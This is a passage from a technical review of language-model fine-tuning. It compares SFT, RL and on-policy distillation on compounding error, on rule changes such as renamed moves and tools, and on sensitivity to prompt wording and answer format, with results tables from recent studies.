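- **The learner can represent the expert's behaviour.** A small model copying a much larger one may not be able to.
- **The learner uses the same parameters at every step.** Transformers do. If each step needed its own separately learned rule, the bound would grow with $T$ again.
- **The total reward is limited.** This is natural if the only reward is for a correct final answer. If every step earns a reward, $R$ grows with $T$, and so does the bound, though linearly and not quadratically.
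- **The expert is consistent.** If the expert's choices vary, as a writer's wording does, the bound shrinks more slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. With a reward at every step, the learner may then need a number of demonstrations proportional to $T^2$.

The theorem also assumes that the learner faces the same kinds of tasks as the expert, so it does not apply when a user's prompt is itself unfamiliar.

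Foster and colleagues tested the prediction with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, in runs of 50 to 500 steps. The learner's shortfall didn't grow with length, and in the Atari game it shrank slightly. The learners had the same architecture as the experts, so they could represent the experts' behaviour. In a third test, a small transformer had to close nested brackets in the right order, and its shortfall did grow with length. Foster and colleagues think this happened because longer sequences need a more complex model, and they found signs of that complexity in the expert's weights.

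They also prove that, under these conditions, no method that consults the expert during training can improve on log-loss imitation for every problem. DAgger can still help with particular problems, such as those where an expert's first move is hard to copy but a wrong first move is easy to correct. The theorem is also consistent with DAgger's success in the racing game, because a linear controller probably couldn't reproduce a person's steering exactly.

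When the learner can't represent the expert, errors can grow with length again. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that next-token prediction may then choose a model whose error is larger than the best available model's by a factor proportional to $T$. Any training objective that adds up a separate loss for each token has this weakness, including those that methods like DAgger use. Another kind of estimator avoids the growth in theory but takes too much computation to be practical.

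### Having a teacher grade the student's text

On-policy distillation applies DAgger's idea to language models. The teacher grades the student's answer by computing the probability of each token given the preceding text, including any mistakes. *CV-OPD* (2026) credits the 2024 work on the GKD method with showing that this can reduce exposure bias, and *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) traces the approach to Ross and colleagues.

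DAgger's expert gives one action, while a teacher model gives a probability for every possible token. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) illustrates the difference with a car at a crossroads. An imitator learns only that the expert turned right, whereas a distilled student could learn that the teacher assigned an 80% probability to turning right.

A common loss is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) writes as an average over the student's own text:

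$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_S \,\|\, \pi_T) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_S}\left[\log \frac{\pi_S(y \mid x)}{\pi_T(y \mid x)}\right],$$

where $\pi_S$ is the student and $\pi_T$ the teacher. Suppose the student writes "Lyon" with a probability of 0.4 where the teacher would give it 0.01. The log ratio is 3.7, a large penalty. If the student writes "Paris" with a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.95, the log ratio is −0.6, so training makes "Paris" more likely. Unlike the SFT loss, this signal can distinguish between answers that nobody demonstrated, provided that the teacher can.

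Zhao and Yu (2026), in *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer*, tested on-policy distillation on three of the agent benchmarks described in the previous section. A Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters taught versions with 2 billion and 4 billion. The table shows success rates, including those for a modified method:

| Model | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B teacher | 63.1% | 33.5% | 32.0% |
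| 2B student, before training | 15.1% | 17.6% | 3.1% |
| 2B student, on-policy distillation | 58.0% | 35.7% | 23.7% |
| 2B student, modified method | 77.9% | 57.9% | 37.9% |
| 4B student, before training | 43.4% | 33.7% | 28.0% |
| 4B student, on-policy distillation | 65.8% | 34.6% | 34.6% |
| 4B student, modified method | 81.9% | 55.9% | 47.8% |

Ordinary on-policy distillation brought the 2B student close to its teacher on ALFWorld. But when an 8B student was trained this way with a different teacher on WebShop, its success rate fell from 23.6% to 20.3%. That teacher succeeded on only 2.9% of the tasks.

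Zhao and Yu also checked whether compounding error explains the method's failures. If it does, the student's mistakes should lead to situations that even the teacher can't handle. They took the points where the untrained 4B student disagreed most with the teacher and had the teacher take over eight times from each. Of the points where the student had gone on to fail, at least one takeover succeeded from 45% on ALFWorld, 14% on WebShop and 52% on ScienceWorld. Many of the student's mistakes were therefore recoverable.

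They attribute this to the teacher grading one token at a time without seeing how the attempt ends. Looking around once more seems reasonable at any moment, but a student that keeps doing so runs out of turns. After ordinary distillation, the 4B student ran out in about a third of its ALFWorld and ScienceWorld attempts and more than half of its WebShop attempts. The modified method first retrains the teacher to grade as if it had seen a successful way to finish. This roughly halved the number of attempts that ran out of turns.

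The experiment had no SFT baseline, so it doesn't show how much the student gained from training on its own text. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) reports that well-tuned training on text written by several teachers recovered their abilities about as well as on-policy distillation. It also cites work in which a student trained with SFT matched its RL-trained teacher when both started from the same base model. Foster's theorem makes this plausible, because a student with the same architecture as its teacher can represent the teacher's behaviour.

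## What happens when the prompt changes the rules used in training?

Along with a question, a prompt often contains rules, such as the values of cards in a game or the names of the commands a model may use. If the rules never change during SFT, the model may fail when a user changes them, even though the prompt states the new rules in full. Rule changes, unlike rewordings that keep the task the same, have produced some of the largest accuracy drops that researchers have attributed to SFT.

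### A card game and a city map

In the best-known study, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which reads both text and images, on two tasks.

In the card game, the model gets four cards and has to write an equation that equals 24, using each card's number once. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the changed version. In the navigation task, the model follows directions through a city. During training it names each turn by compass direction, such as "north", and in the changed version it has to say "left", "right", "slightly left" or "slightly right".

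The model first went through some SFT on the original rules. From that checkpoint, Chu and colleagues continued with either more SFT or RL, using the same amount of computation for each. The table shows accuracy under the changed rules, as the share of hands solved in the card game and the share of correct steps in navigation.

| Task | Shared starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
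| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The drop from 80.8% to 1.3% is striking because the new rule requires such a small change. A typical instruction reads "turn left to face east", so the model only has to copy "left" instead of "east". In one failure that Chu and colleagues show, the model still answered with a compass direction.

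The scoring probably makes the drop look larger than it is. "Forward" has the same name under both rules, so a model trained only on the old names should still get those steps right. But an attempt ends after two wrong tries at a step, and the routes shown as examples all begin with a turn, so a model that can't name the first turn never gets to the forward steps.

The SFT and RL runs started from the same model, which had already been through SFT and handled the changed navigation rules well. Further SFT destroyed that ability, while RL preserved and improved it. RL also depended on the right amount of SFT beforehand. Without any, RL on the card game failed because the model wrote rambling answers, in one case a Python program. When RL started from a heavily overtrained SFT checkpoint, with less than 1% accuracy on the changed navigation rules, it couldn't restore the lost ability.

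The card game is weaker evidence. Its changed version always includes a face card, so the model has to calculate with card values above 10, which never appeared in training. The model also gets up to five tries per hand, with feedback after each. RL gave it practice at using this feedback, whereas the SFT examples contained only correct first answers. In separate RL runs, accuracy under the changed rule rose by 6 percentage points when the model had ten tries, but by only 0.5 points when it had one.

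Chu and colleagues also tried SFT on examples that included mistakes and feedback. Accuracy under the changed rule still fell, and they attributed the drop to "the fundamental nature of SFT training rather than the SFT data". However, face cards counted as 10 in all of those examples, so the new data didn't vary the rule that the test changed.

### When the ability disappears

Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, repeated the card game with the same Llama model and tested it throughout SFT:

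| SFT checkpoint | Training rule | Changed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24.8% | 16.2% |
| 300 | 37.2% | 16.2% |
| 600 | 50.0% | 11.5% |
| 900 | 70.1% | 5.1% |
| 1,200 | 76.1% | 4.7% |

Accuracy under the changed rule peaked early and then fell, while accuracy under the training rule kept rising. A developer who tracked only accuracy under the training rule would see no reason to stop training. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) describes a similar early peak, about 20% of the way through SFT in one example.

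Jin and colleagues split the task into converting the cards to numbers and finding a formula. After about the 50th checkpoint, the model increasingly failed to convert face cards by the new rule stated in the prompt. Its arithmetic was improving, though, since it became more likely to find a formula when it did convert them correctly.

RL recovered much of the lost accuracy but rarely beat the early peak. For a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, the best accuracy after RL was 19.7%, the same as after a small amount of SFT alone. Starting RL from a late SFT checkpoint could lower accuracy, in one case from 14.1% to 7.7%. The test had only 234 hands, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

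### Sokoban with new names for the moves

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) investigated why models fail under changed rules. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

A search program solved puzzles on a 6×6 grid with one box, producing 3,981 positions, each paired with the right move. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer with only the move, which was always "Up", "Down", "Left" or "Right". They then tested the models with prompts that renamed the moves as numbers, letters or a mixture of symbols, such as an asterisk for up and M for right.

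With the usual names, Qwen solved 98% of puzzles and Llama 92%. With any of the three new sets, both solved none.

A model might score zero because the unfamiliar prompt disrupted its ability to solve puzzles, or because it found the right moves but gave their old names. Lin and colleagues built a "fake" test to distinguish these two cases. Its prompt specifies numbers for the moves, but the scoring program accepts only the old names, so a model that follows the instructions scores zero.

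Qwen solved 93% of puzzles in the fake test and Llama 90%, nearly as many as with ordinary prompts. Each solution requires a series of correct moves, so luck can't explain these scores. The grid was different every time, so the models must have used that part of the prompt. But they answered as if the list of new names, which had never varied in training, were not there. The models could therefore still solve the puzzles, and scored zero in the renamed tests because they didn't follow one instruction.

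Lin and colleagues also tracked how often the models' answers used the permitted names. Early in SFT most answers did, but the share then fell quickly. This matches the loss of card conversion that Jin and colleagues observed.

The card game gave the same result for Llama. It solved 71% of hands under the training rule, none when face cards counted as 5, and 68% in a fake version that stated new values but scored answers by the old ones. Qwen, by contrast, solved 23% of hands when face cards counted as 5 and only 1% in the fake version, so it hadn't simply kept using the old values.

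### Why an unchanging rule stops mattering

Lin and colleagues call their explanation the frozen-prompt hypothesis. Write $s$ for the puzzle, $c$ for the rules and $y^*$ for the reference answer. If every training prompt has the same rules $c_0$, the SFT loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid s, c_0)\right].$$

The training loss depends only on what the model does under the training rules, $c_0$. One model might look up the name for an upward move in the prompt, while another always writes "Up". Both write "Up" under $c_0$, so their losses are identical, but only the first can handle a new name.

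The formula shows why SFT allows the second habit, but not why a model that started out following new names would acquire it. Shared parameters are a likely reason. Raising the probability of "Up" under the usual rules also tends to raise it under other rules, and no training example brings it back down. Ren and Sutherland saw a similar effect when training on a handwritten 4 made their network more likely to label a 9 as a 4.

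If this explanation is right, varying the rules during training should solve the problem. For each Sokoban example, Lin and colleagues replaced the names of the four moves with random words and defined those words in the prompt. A model that picks one of the four words without checking their meanings has an average loss of at least log 4, or about 1.39, per move, while one that uses the stated meanings can bring its loss close to zero.

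The table shows the share of puzzles that Qwen solved. Some versions also learned from a chain of thought, which is reasoning written out before the answer.

| Training | Usual names | Numbers | Letters | Symbols | Fake test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on bare answers | 98% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| SFT on bare answers, varied names | 91% | 89% | 92% | 84% | 0% |
| SFT with chain of thought | 100% | 80% | 73% | 22% | 3% |
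| SFT with chain of thought, varied names | 100% | 98% | 97% | 100% | 0% |
| RL | 90% | 69% | 76% | 55% | 0% |

Varying the names, without changing the loss function, raised Qwen's scores on the three renamed tests from zero to between 84% and 92% and lowered its score on the fake test to zero. Llama improved just as much, to between 85% and 91%. Accuracy on the usual names fell slightly, from 98% to 91% for Qwen and from 92% to 91% for Llama.

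Lin and colleagues also tried keeping the original data and penalising the model for moving away from its starting parameters. The strongest penalty raised Llama's scores on the renamed Sokoban tests to between 48% and 67%, but lowered its score with the usual names to 77%. In the card game, even the weakest penalty cut accuracy under the training rule from 71% to 56%, and accuracy with new card values rose to 25% at most. Keeping the model close to its starting parameters helps it follow new rules but makes the task harder to learn.

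### Harder puzzles need something else

Following new names is different from solving harder puzzles. Lin and colleagues tested the same Qwen models on a larger grid, on two boxes, and on both together:

| Training | 10×10 grid, one box | 6×6 grid, two boxes | 10×10 grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on bare answers | 64% | 35% | 19% |
| SFT on bare answers, varied names | 53% | 33% | 9% |
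| SFT with chain of thought | 53% | 57% | 28% |
| SFT with chain of thought, varied names | 74% | 58% | 40% |
| RL | 34% | 36% | 10% |

Varying the names lowered scores somewhat here. Training on written reasoning helped with two boxes, and combining it with varied names gave the best result on every test.

In the card game, training Llama on bare answers with varied card values raised its accuracy from zero to 64% when face cards were worth 5, but only to 6% when they were worth 11, 12 and 13. Chu and colleagues used 11, 12 and 13, so their card test combined a new rule with unfamiliar arithmetic. Varying the rules in training helped Llama with the new rule but not with the arithmetic.

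Llama scored 86% on that test with chain of thought, even though the card values never varied in training. So training on an unchanging prompt does not always make a model ignore the rules in it. This may be because written reasoning restates the rules before applying them, which gives the model practice in using them. As *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* points out, Chu and colleagues trained without long chains of thought, so their results are weak evidence about SFT on modern reasoning data.

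### How strong the replication is

The fake test and the recovery with varied names strongly support the frozen-prompt explanation for Sokoban. The study's broader claim, that SFT can match or surpass RL, is less well supported.

The study by Lin and colleagues covers only two tasks and two fairly small models. Its RL baseline for Llama on Sokoban was weak, solving only 43% of puzzles with the usual names, so that model's low scores on the variants are weak evidence about RL in general. Qwen's RL run is a fairer comparison. Without varied names in training, chain-of-thought SFT did about as well as RL on numbers and letters but much worse on symbols. Lin and colleagues report no RL run with varied names, though varying the names might have improved RL as well.

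The chains of thought also came from a newer model, Qwen3-8B, which Lin and colleagues had first trained by RL on each task. They sampled 16 answers per prompt and kept the correct ones. SFT passed this reasoning on, but RL had helped to produce it.

For each method, Lin and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the highest average score across the ordinary test and all the variants except the fake one. A developer who doesn't know which changes users will make couldn't choose a checkpoint this way, so the reported scores are probably optimistic. This makes small differences between SFT and RL less reliable, but it can't explain the jump from zero to about 90%, because the checkpoint for SFT on bare answers was chosen the same way.

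Neither study covers transfer between subjects, such as from mathematics to science. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that SFT matched RL on this kind of transfer when it had as many samples.

### Agents whose tools change

Software providers often rename or revise tools, so agents face this problem in practice. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the action names in 16 agent environments with either synonyms or meaningless symbols, but kept a full description of each action in the prompt.

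AgentLM-14b, an older model fine-tuned on recordings of successful tasks, scored 61.2 on the simulated shop WebShop when the actions had their original names, 4.4 when they were replaced with synonyms and 3.1 when they were replaced with symbols. GPT-3.5, which did not have this fine-tuning, scored 46.0, 56.4 and 50.5. Another fine-tuned agent kept trying to "click" after the action was renamed "press", even when error messages listed the permitted actions.

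Gu and colleagues also fine-tuned newer models themselves. The results for Qwen3-8B varied by task:

| Task | Stage | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Before SFT | 10.8 | 13.3 | 14.6 |
| WebShop | After SFT | 86.4 | 80.4 | 84.7 |
| ScienceWorld | Before SFT | 60.1 | 55.3 | 50.8 |
| ScienceWorld | After SFT | 86.2 | 67.1 | 59.5 |
| ALFWorld | Before SFT | 46.0 | 47.0 | 52.0 |
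| ALFWorld | After SFT | 51.0 | 36.5 | 37.5 |

On WebShop, nearly all of the improvement remained with the new names. On ScienceWorld, about half or less remained, and on ALFWorld, the fine-tuned model did worse with new names than it had before training. SFT doesn't always lead to collapse. The older and newer models have different base models and training data, so the comparison doesn't show which of these made the difference.

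Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, confirmed the WebShop failure on a smaller AgentLM model, whose score fell from 78.9 to 5.5 when "search" and "click" became "find" and "press". They then trained it to make the same choices whatever the actions were called, which raised its score with the synonyms to 76.0. When they swapped the original names, so that "click" meant search and vice versa, the model scored zero both before and after this training, so misleading names are evidently harder to overcome than unfamiliar ones.

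RL doesn't automatically solve the problem either. As Tajdini and colleagues point out, a model that reads tool descriptions and one that relies on familiar names earn the same reward if the names never change. They tested a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on requests for a cheap or fast option, where the better tool had an unfamiliar name. Replacing all the tool names with neutral labels raised accuracy by 18 points before RL and 17 points after, so RL hardly reduced the influence of names.

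In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) changed both the names of tools and what the tools do. In one test, a tool that had multiplied a value by 0.5 in training now multiplied it by 0.1, and its description gave the new number. The SFT model was more likely than the RL model to keep using the old number. But when two tools had to run in the opposite order, both models' accuracy fell sharply, and both often invented a requirement for the old order.

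Lv and colleagues then added different kinds of variation to the SFT data. The first three result columns show the change in accuracy from the ordinary test, in percentage points. The last column shows how often the model correctly refused an impossible task.

| Variation added | Familiar tool now forbidden | Tool's response names a replacement | Tool order reversed | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
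| None | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2% |
| Tool names and descriptions | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1% |
| Unexpected responses | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7% |
| Errors with no way to recover | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2% |
| All three | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6% |

Each kind of variation helped most with the failure it resembled, although varied names and descriptions also helped with reversed order. The model learned to refuse only from examples of unrecoverable errors. This fits the frozen-prompt explanation. A model learns to respond to the parts of its input that vary in training, so developers have to anticipate what will change.

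Tajdini and colleagues tried to reduce this dependence by penalising a model for choosing different tools when only their presentation changed. In RL experiments, models trained with this penalty scored 2 to 3 points higher than those given varied training alone on the kinds of change least like those in training. Even with the penalty, the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 75% on the original tools to 42% when a cheaper or faster tool was available but the request didn't ask for one.

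## Does fine-tuning make a model more sensitive to wording and format?

A prompt can differ from the training prompts without changing any rules. A user might reword the same task, ask the same question but require a different answer format, or ask for something unrelated. Rewording usually hurts a fine-tuned model's performance only a little, but unrelated requests can reveal large losses.

### The same task in other words

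Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models of three sizes that could already follow instructions in general. Each of the 10,000 training examples contained the same instruction, a search query and a passage, and the model had to answer "Relevant" or "Irrelevant". Choi then tested the models on paraphrases of the instruction.

In the test, each model ranked 100 passages per query by how much more probability it gave to "Relevant" than to "Irrelevant". Each model did this with ten paraphrases of the instruction, none identical to the one used in training. The ranking score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the best passages are nearer the top of the first ten results.

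Choi defines instruction sensitivity as the standard deviation of the scores across paraphrases. With $K$ paraphrases, a score of $M_k$ on each and an average of $\bar M$, it is

$$S = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(M_k - \bar M\right)^2}.$$

A model that scored equally badly on every wording would have a sensitivity of zero, so the measure has to be read alongside the average score. Choi ran the experiment with a short training instruction and again with a long one that defined relevance in detail:

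| Model | Average score before SFT | Average after SFT, short instruction | Average after SFT, long instruction | Sensitivity before SFT | Sensitivity after SFT, short instruction | Sensitivity after SFT, long instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.3745 | 0.5244 | 0.5015 | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.6383 | 0.7240 | 0.7096 | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7096 | 0.7405 | 0.7293 | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |

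SFT reduced sensitivity by 67% to 71% in the smallest model and by 54% to 57% in the 4B model, mostly by raising scores on the wordings the models had handled worst. With the short instruction, the 1.7B model's score on its worst paraphrase rose from 0.20 to 0.48, while its score on its best paraphrase rose only from 0.48 to 0.54.

The 8B model varied little to begin with, and neither of its changes in sensitivity was statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two training instructions was more reliable, and a third instruction, which was also stricter than the short one, gave a similar result to the long one. But even after training on the long instruction, the 8B model improved on eight of the ten paraphrases and lost at most about 0.01 on the other two, far less than the losses under changed rules.

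Results from other model families were mixed. Gemma-2-9B became less sensitive after training on the short instruction and stayed about the same after training on the long one. Mistral-7B hardly changed with either.

### When the scoring method changes the verdict

Choi also trained the 8B model to judge whether products matched shopping searches, using two instructions in separate runs, and scored the results in two ways. In free generation, the model writes an answer by taking the most probable token at each step, and a program reads the label from it. In forced choice, the program computes the model's probability for each complete label and picks the more probable one.

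Under free generation, sensitivity rose from 0.0121 before SFT to 0.0141 and 0.0171 after it. Under forced choice, it went from 0.0136 to 0.0119 and 0.0138, with no consistent increase. Average accuracy after SFT was about 67% with either method. About 99.8% of the freely generated answers contained a valid label, so badly formatted answers can't explain the difference between the methods.

Free generation and forced choice can disagree when a label has more than one token. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.48 to the first token of "Irrelevant" and 0.45 to "Relevant", which is a single token. Free generation starts writing "Irrelevant". If the rest of that word has a probability of 0.9, the whole label has a probability of 0.43, so forced choice picks "Relevant". In such close cases, small changes in wording can affect the two methods differently. Choi doesn't identify the exact cause,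 and the changes in sensitivity amount to half a percentage point of accuracy at most, so some of the disagreement may be chance.

The shopping test's ten instructions included the ones used in training, and the results did show some dependence on that wording. Under free generation, one model gained 5.5 percentage points on its own training instruction but an average of only 1.1 points on the other nine. The other model gained 3.1 and 1.2 points, respectively. A model can therefore become more sensitive to wording by improving unevenly, even if it gets no worse on unfamiliar wordings overall.

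### Why rewording is an easy test

Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, tested how rewording prompts affected 12 models they had trained to draw random numbers from a stated distribution. Every training prompt used the same template. The test prompts phrased the request as a polite question, gave the parameters as structured data (JSON), or began with an irrelevant sentence about the weather.

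They measured each model's error as how far its next-token probabilities were from the correct ones. For all 12 models, the fine-tuned version had a lower error on its worst wording than the original had on its best. The original Qwen3-14B's error ranged from 2.96 to 4.50 depending on the wording. After training with the ordinary SFT loss on sampled numbers, it ranged from 0.34 to 0.36.

Smaller models were less consistent across versions of the prompt. After the same training, Qwen3-1.7B had an error of 1.10 on the JSON version and 0.53 to 0.73 on the others. Training narrowed this spread in absolute terms but widened it relative to the model's average error. The rewordings were also mild, since two of the three only added words around the original request.

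Raja and Vats (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, report a similar result for GPT-2 models that judged film reviews. After fine-tuning on one style of prompt, the models stayed accurate on two others. When the researchers put a few examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning, accuracy dropped sharply once the labels changed from "positive" and "negative" to "good" and "bad". The comparison isn't quite fair, because the fine-tuned models were classifiers that output a category instead of writing a word, so new label names couldn't affect their accuracy.

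Paraphrasing an instruction is also a much smaller change than renaming the moves in Sokoban, because the right answer stays the same, so a model that ignores the instruction and does the task it practised will still be correct. Low sensitivity to wording is therefore consistent with the frozen-prompt explanation in the previous section, and doesn't show that a fine-tuned model would follow an instruction to do something new.

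If a model gives different answers to different wordings of a question, developers can train it to be consistent without labelled answers. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) has a model answer 4 to 15 wordings of each question. If more than half of the answers agree, the majority answer becomes the reference answer for every wording. A second loss term pulls the less confident predictions towards the more confident ones.

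Across 11 datasets, this method raised agreement between wordings by an average of 11.6% and F1, a measure of classification accuracy, by 8.9%. Ordinary cross-entropy on the majority answers raised F1 by 8.4% by itself. The method also helped with wordings held out of training. When the majority answer is wrong, however, training makes the model consistently wrong.

### The same question in another answer format

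Changing the answer format demands more of a model than rewording the instruction. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (*Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, 2026) took 11,842 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks and rewrote each one as a true/false statement, a sentence with a blank and an open-ended question. They made three paraphrases of each question in each of the four formats, and counted a question as solved in a format if the model got at least two of the three right.

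They then fine-tuned GLM4-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, on several versions of the training questions and tested it on different questions:

| Training | Multiple choice | True/false | Fill-in | Open-ended | Solved in at least one format | Solved in all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 62.6% | 24.8% | 26.6% | 76.7% | 12.1% |
| Multiple choice only | 53.2% | 63.5% | 22.6% | 26.6% | 81.6% | 12.1% |
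| Random 30% of questions in all formats, the rest as multiple choice | 51.6% | 73.9% | 28.0% | 30.7% | 90.4% | 17.0% |
| All questions in all formats | 52.7% | 77.5% | 32.5% | 34.2% | 92.2% | 19.6% |

Training on multiple choice alone improved multiple-choice answers by 5.5 percentage points but did not increase the number of questions the model solved in all four formats. Every run used the same loss function, and the run with 30% of questions in every format had the same number of training examples, so its gains came from variety rather than extra training.

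Liu and colleagues measure robustness by taking the questions a model solves in at least one of the four formats and calculating the share it solves in all four. This share was 15.8% before training, 14.8% after multiple-choice training and 21.3% after training on every format. They conclude that multiple-choice training can reduce robustness.

That conclusion is shaky, because guessing gets half of true/false questions right. Lucky guesses increase the number of questions solved in at least one format, which lowers the ratio. Another measure counts only the questions that the model solved in the fill-in format, where it did worst before training. The model solved 49% of these in all four formats before training, 53% after multiple-choice training and 60% after training on every format. By this measure, multiple-choice training did no harm, although training on every format helped more.

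The gaps between formats also partly reflect the different skills each format requires. A model may recognise the right answer in a list, or reach it by ruling out the others, without being able to produce it unaided. Fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions gives it no practice at producing answers.

Llama-3.1-8B followed the same pattern. It solved 6.7% of questions in all four formats before training, 6.8% after multiple-choice training and 13.4% after training on every format. Size also helped. Before training, the 32B GLM4 model solved 26.0%, more than the 9B model did after any of its training, and training on every format raised its score to 31.1%.

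The benefit was much smaller on BIG-Bench Hard, a separate set of reasoning problems. GLM4-9B's accuracy on the open-ended problems was 23.4% before training, 24.6% after training on every format and 22.3% after training on multiple-choice questions.

### How pretraining reduced the need for matching formats

An older experiment suggests that a fine-tuned model's sensitivity to format depends partly on how much pretraining it had before fine-tuning. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) took checkpoints of OLMo-1B from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned them on tasks such as writing summaries. The training prompts followed a fixed template with headings. The test prompts used that template, a plain-English instruction or the bare input, each preceded by four worked examples.

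Results for early checkpoints depended heavily on using the training template. By late pretraining, the plain-English instruction worked about as well as the template, and the same was true for the finished Llama 3 8B. The bare input gave the worst results, but the model then had to work out the task from the examples alone. Sun and Dredze infer that fine-tuning teaches a model how to present its answers, while pretraining builds the ability to follow instructions.

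Switching to a different kind of task did far more damage. OLMo checkpoints fine-tuned on classification, which calls for a single label, scored 61.4% lower than their base models on writing summaries and questions. Fine-tuning on writing tasks did no measurable harm to classification, where scores changed by only 0.3%. The comparison is uneven, however, because the researchers scored classification by comparing label probabilities, and the base models were already close to guessing, so their scores had little room to fall.

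### Short answers to everything

Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, examined this kind of damage more closely. They fine-tuned each of three chat models, with 3 to 4 billion parameters, separately on 9,600 questions about recent biomedical articles and 9,600 about energy and engineering documents. The reference answers were short factual statements, averaging about 30 tokens.

The models learned many of the new facts. SmolLM3-3B, for example, answered 21 percentage points more of the biomedical questions correctly. But its score on IFEval, which tests obedience to explicit instructions such as writing only in lowercase, fell from 71% to 9%. The table gives averages over all six combinations of model and subject:

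| Benchmark | What the model must do | Change in accuracy (points) | Median words before | Median words after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Follow explicit instructions | −44.9 | 190 | 20 |
| MATH-500 | Solve mathematics problems | −28.0 | 242 | 42 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Solve reasoning problems | −36.0 | 122 | 54 |
| HumanEval+ | Write programs | −30.5 | 46 | 23 |
| MMLU | Rank the options in exam questions | −0.4 | None written | None written |

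Scores on the four benchmarks that required written answers fell by an average of 35 points, while MMLU scores never changed by more than 3 points in any combination. For MMLU, the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer options, so the model didn't have to write anything.

The written answers suggest that the fine-tuned models copied the style of their training data. One prompt asked for an all-lowercase letter urging a friend to vote. The original model wrote 155 words, while the fine-tuned model wrote only "Please go and vote in the upcoming election." Fine-tuning probably did not wipe out general knowledge, since that should have lowered MMLU scores too.

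Brevity caused other failures besides missed length requirements. On IFEval, the pass rate fell by 11 points for length requirements but by at least 55 points for requirements about structure or specific content. On BIG-Bench Hard, the share of responses from which the scoring program couldn't extract an answer rose from 6% to 45%. A model that answers a mathematics problem in 42 words instead of 242 is probably also skipping much of its working.

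No training example contained a request for a letter or a proof, so the SFT loss didn't penalise one-line answers to such requests.

MMLU isn't a perfect control, because it differs from the other benchmarks in content as well as in scoring. Answering a multiple-choice exam question may require only recall, while MATH-500 problems require several steps, so an unchanged MMLU score doesn't prove that the model kept its mathematical skill. A better test would score the same questions both ways, as Choi did with shopping searches.

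Baldelli and colleagues saw a similar loss in some of the models they had trained to output only a number. After ordinary SFT, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K fell from 62% to 3%, while Qwen3-14B's went from 86% to 88%. They suggest that practice with short, direct answers shifts models away from long reasoning, though this effect would have to be much stronger in some models than in others.

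### Rehearsing ordinary answers

The remedy in InstructReplay is to remind the model how it used to answer. Before fine-tuning, the original model answers 9,600 general instructions, covering mathematics, code, translation, academic tasks and instruction following. During fine-tuning, each batch contains as many of these saved answers as new factual ones. The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{facts}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{h}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h)\big)\right],$$

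where $L_{\text{facts}}$ is the SFT loss on the new answers, averaged per token, and $h$ is an instruction followed by the saved answer up to some point. The original model's next-token probabilities are $p_0$, and $\lambda$, set to 0.25, controls how strongly training holds the new model to them.

Shi and colleagues compared this with several variations to find out which part of the method mattered:

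| What the model rehearsed | Change on IFEval (points) | Length of IFEval replies, relative to original | Average decline on five benchmarks (points) | Gain on new facts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary SFT) | −44.9 | 11% | 28.1 | 15.2 |
| Its original predictions on the new factual answers | −43.3 | 19% | 20.6 | 14.0 |
| Text it had written without any prompt | −14.2 | 62% | 9.2 | 15.6 |
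| General instructions, with a dataset's answers | −7.4 | 74% | 7.5 | 15.7 |
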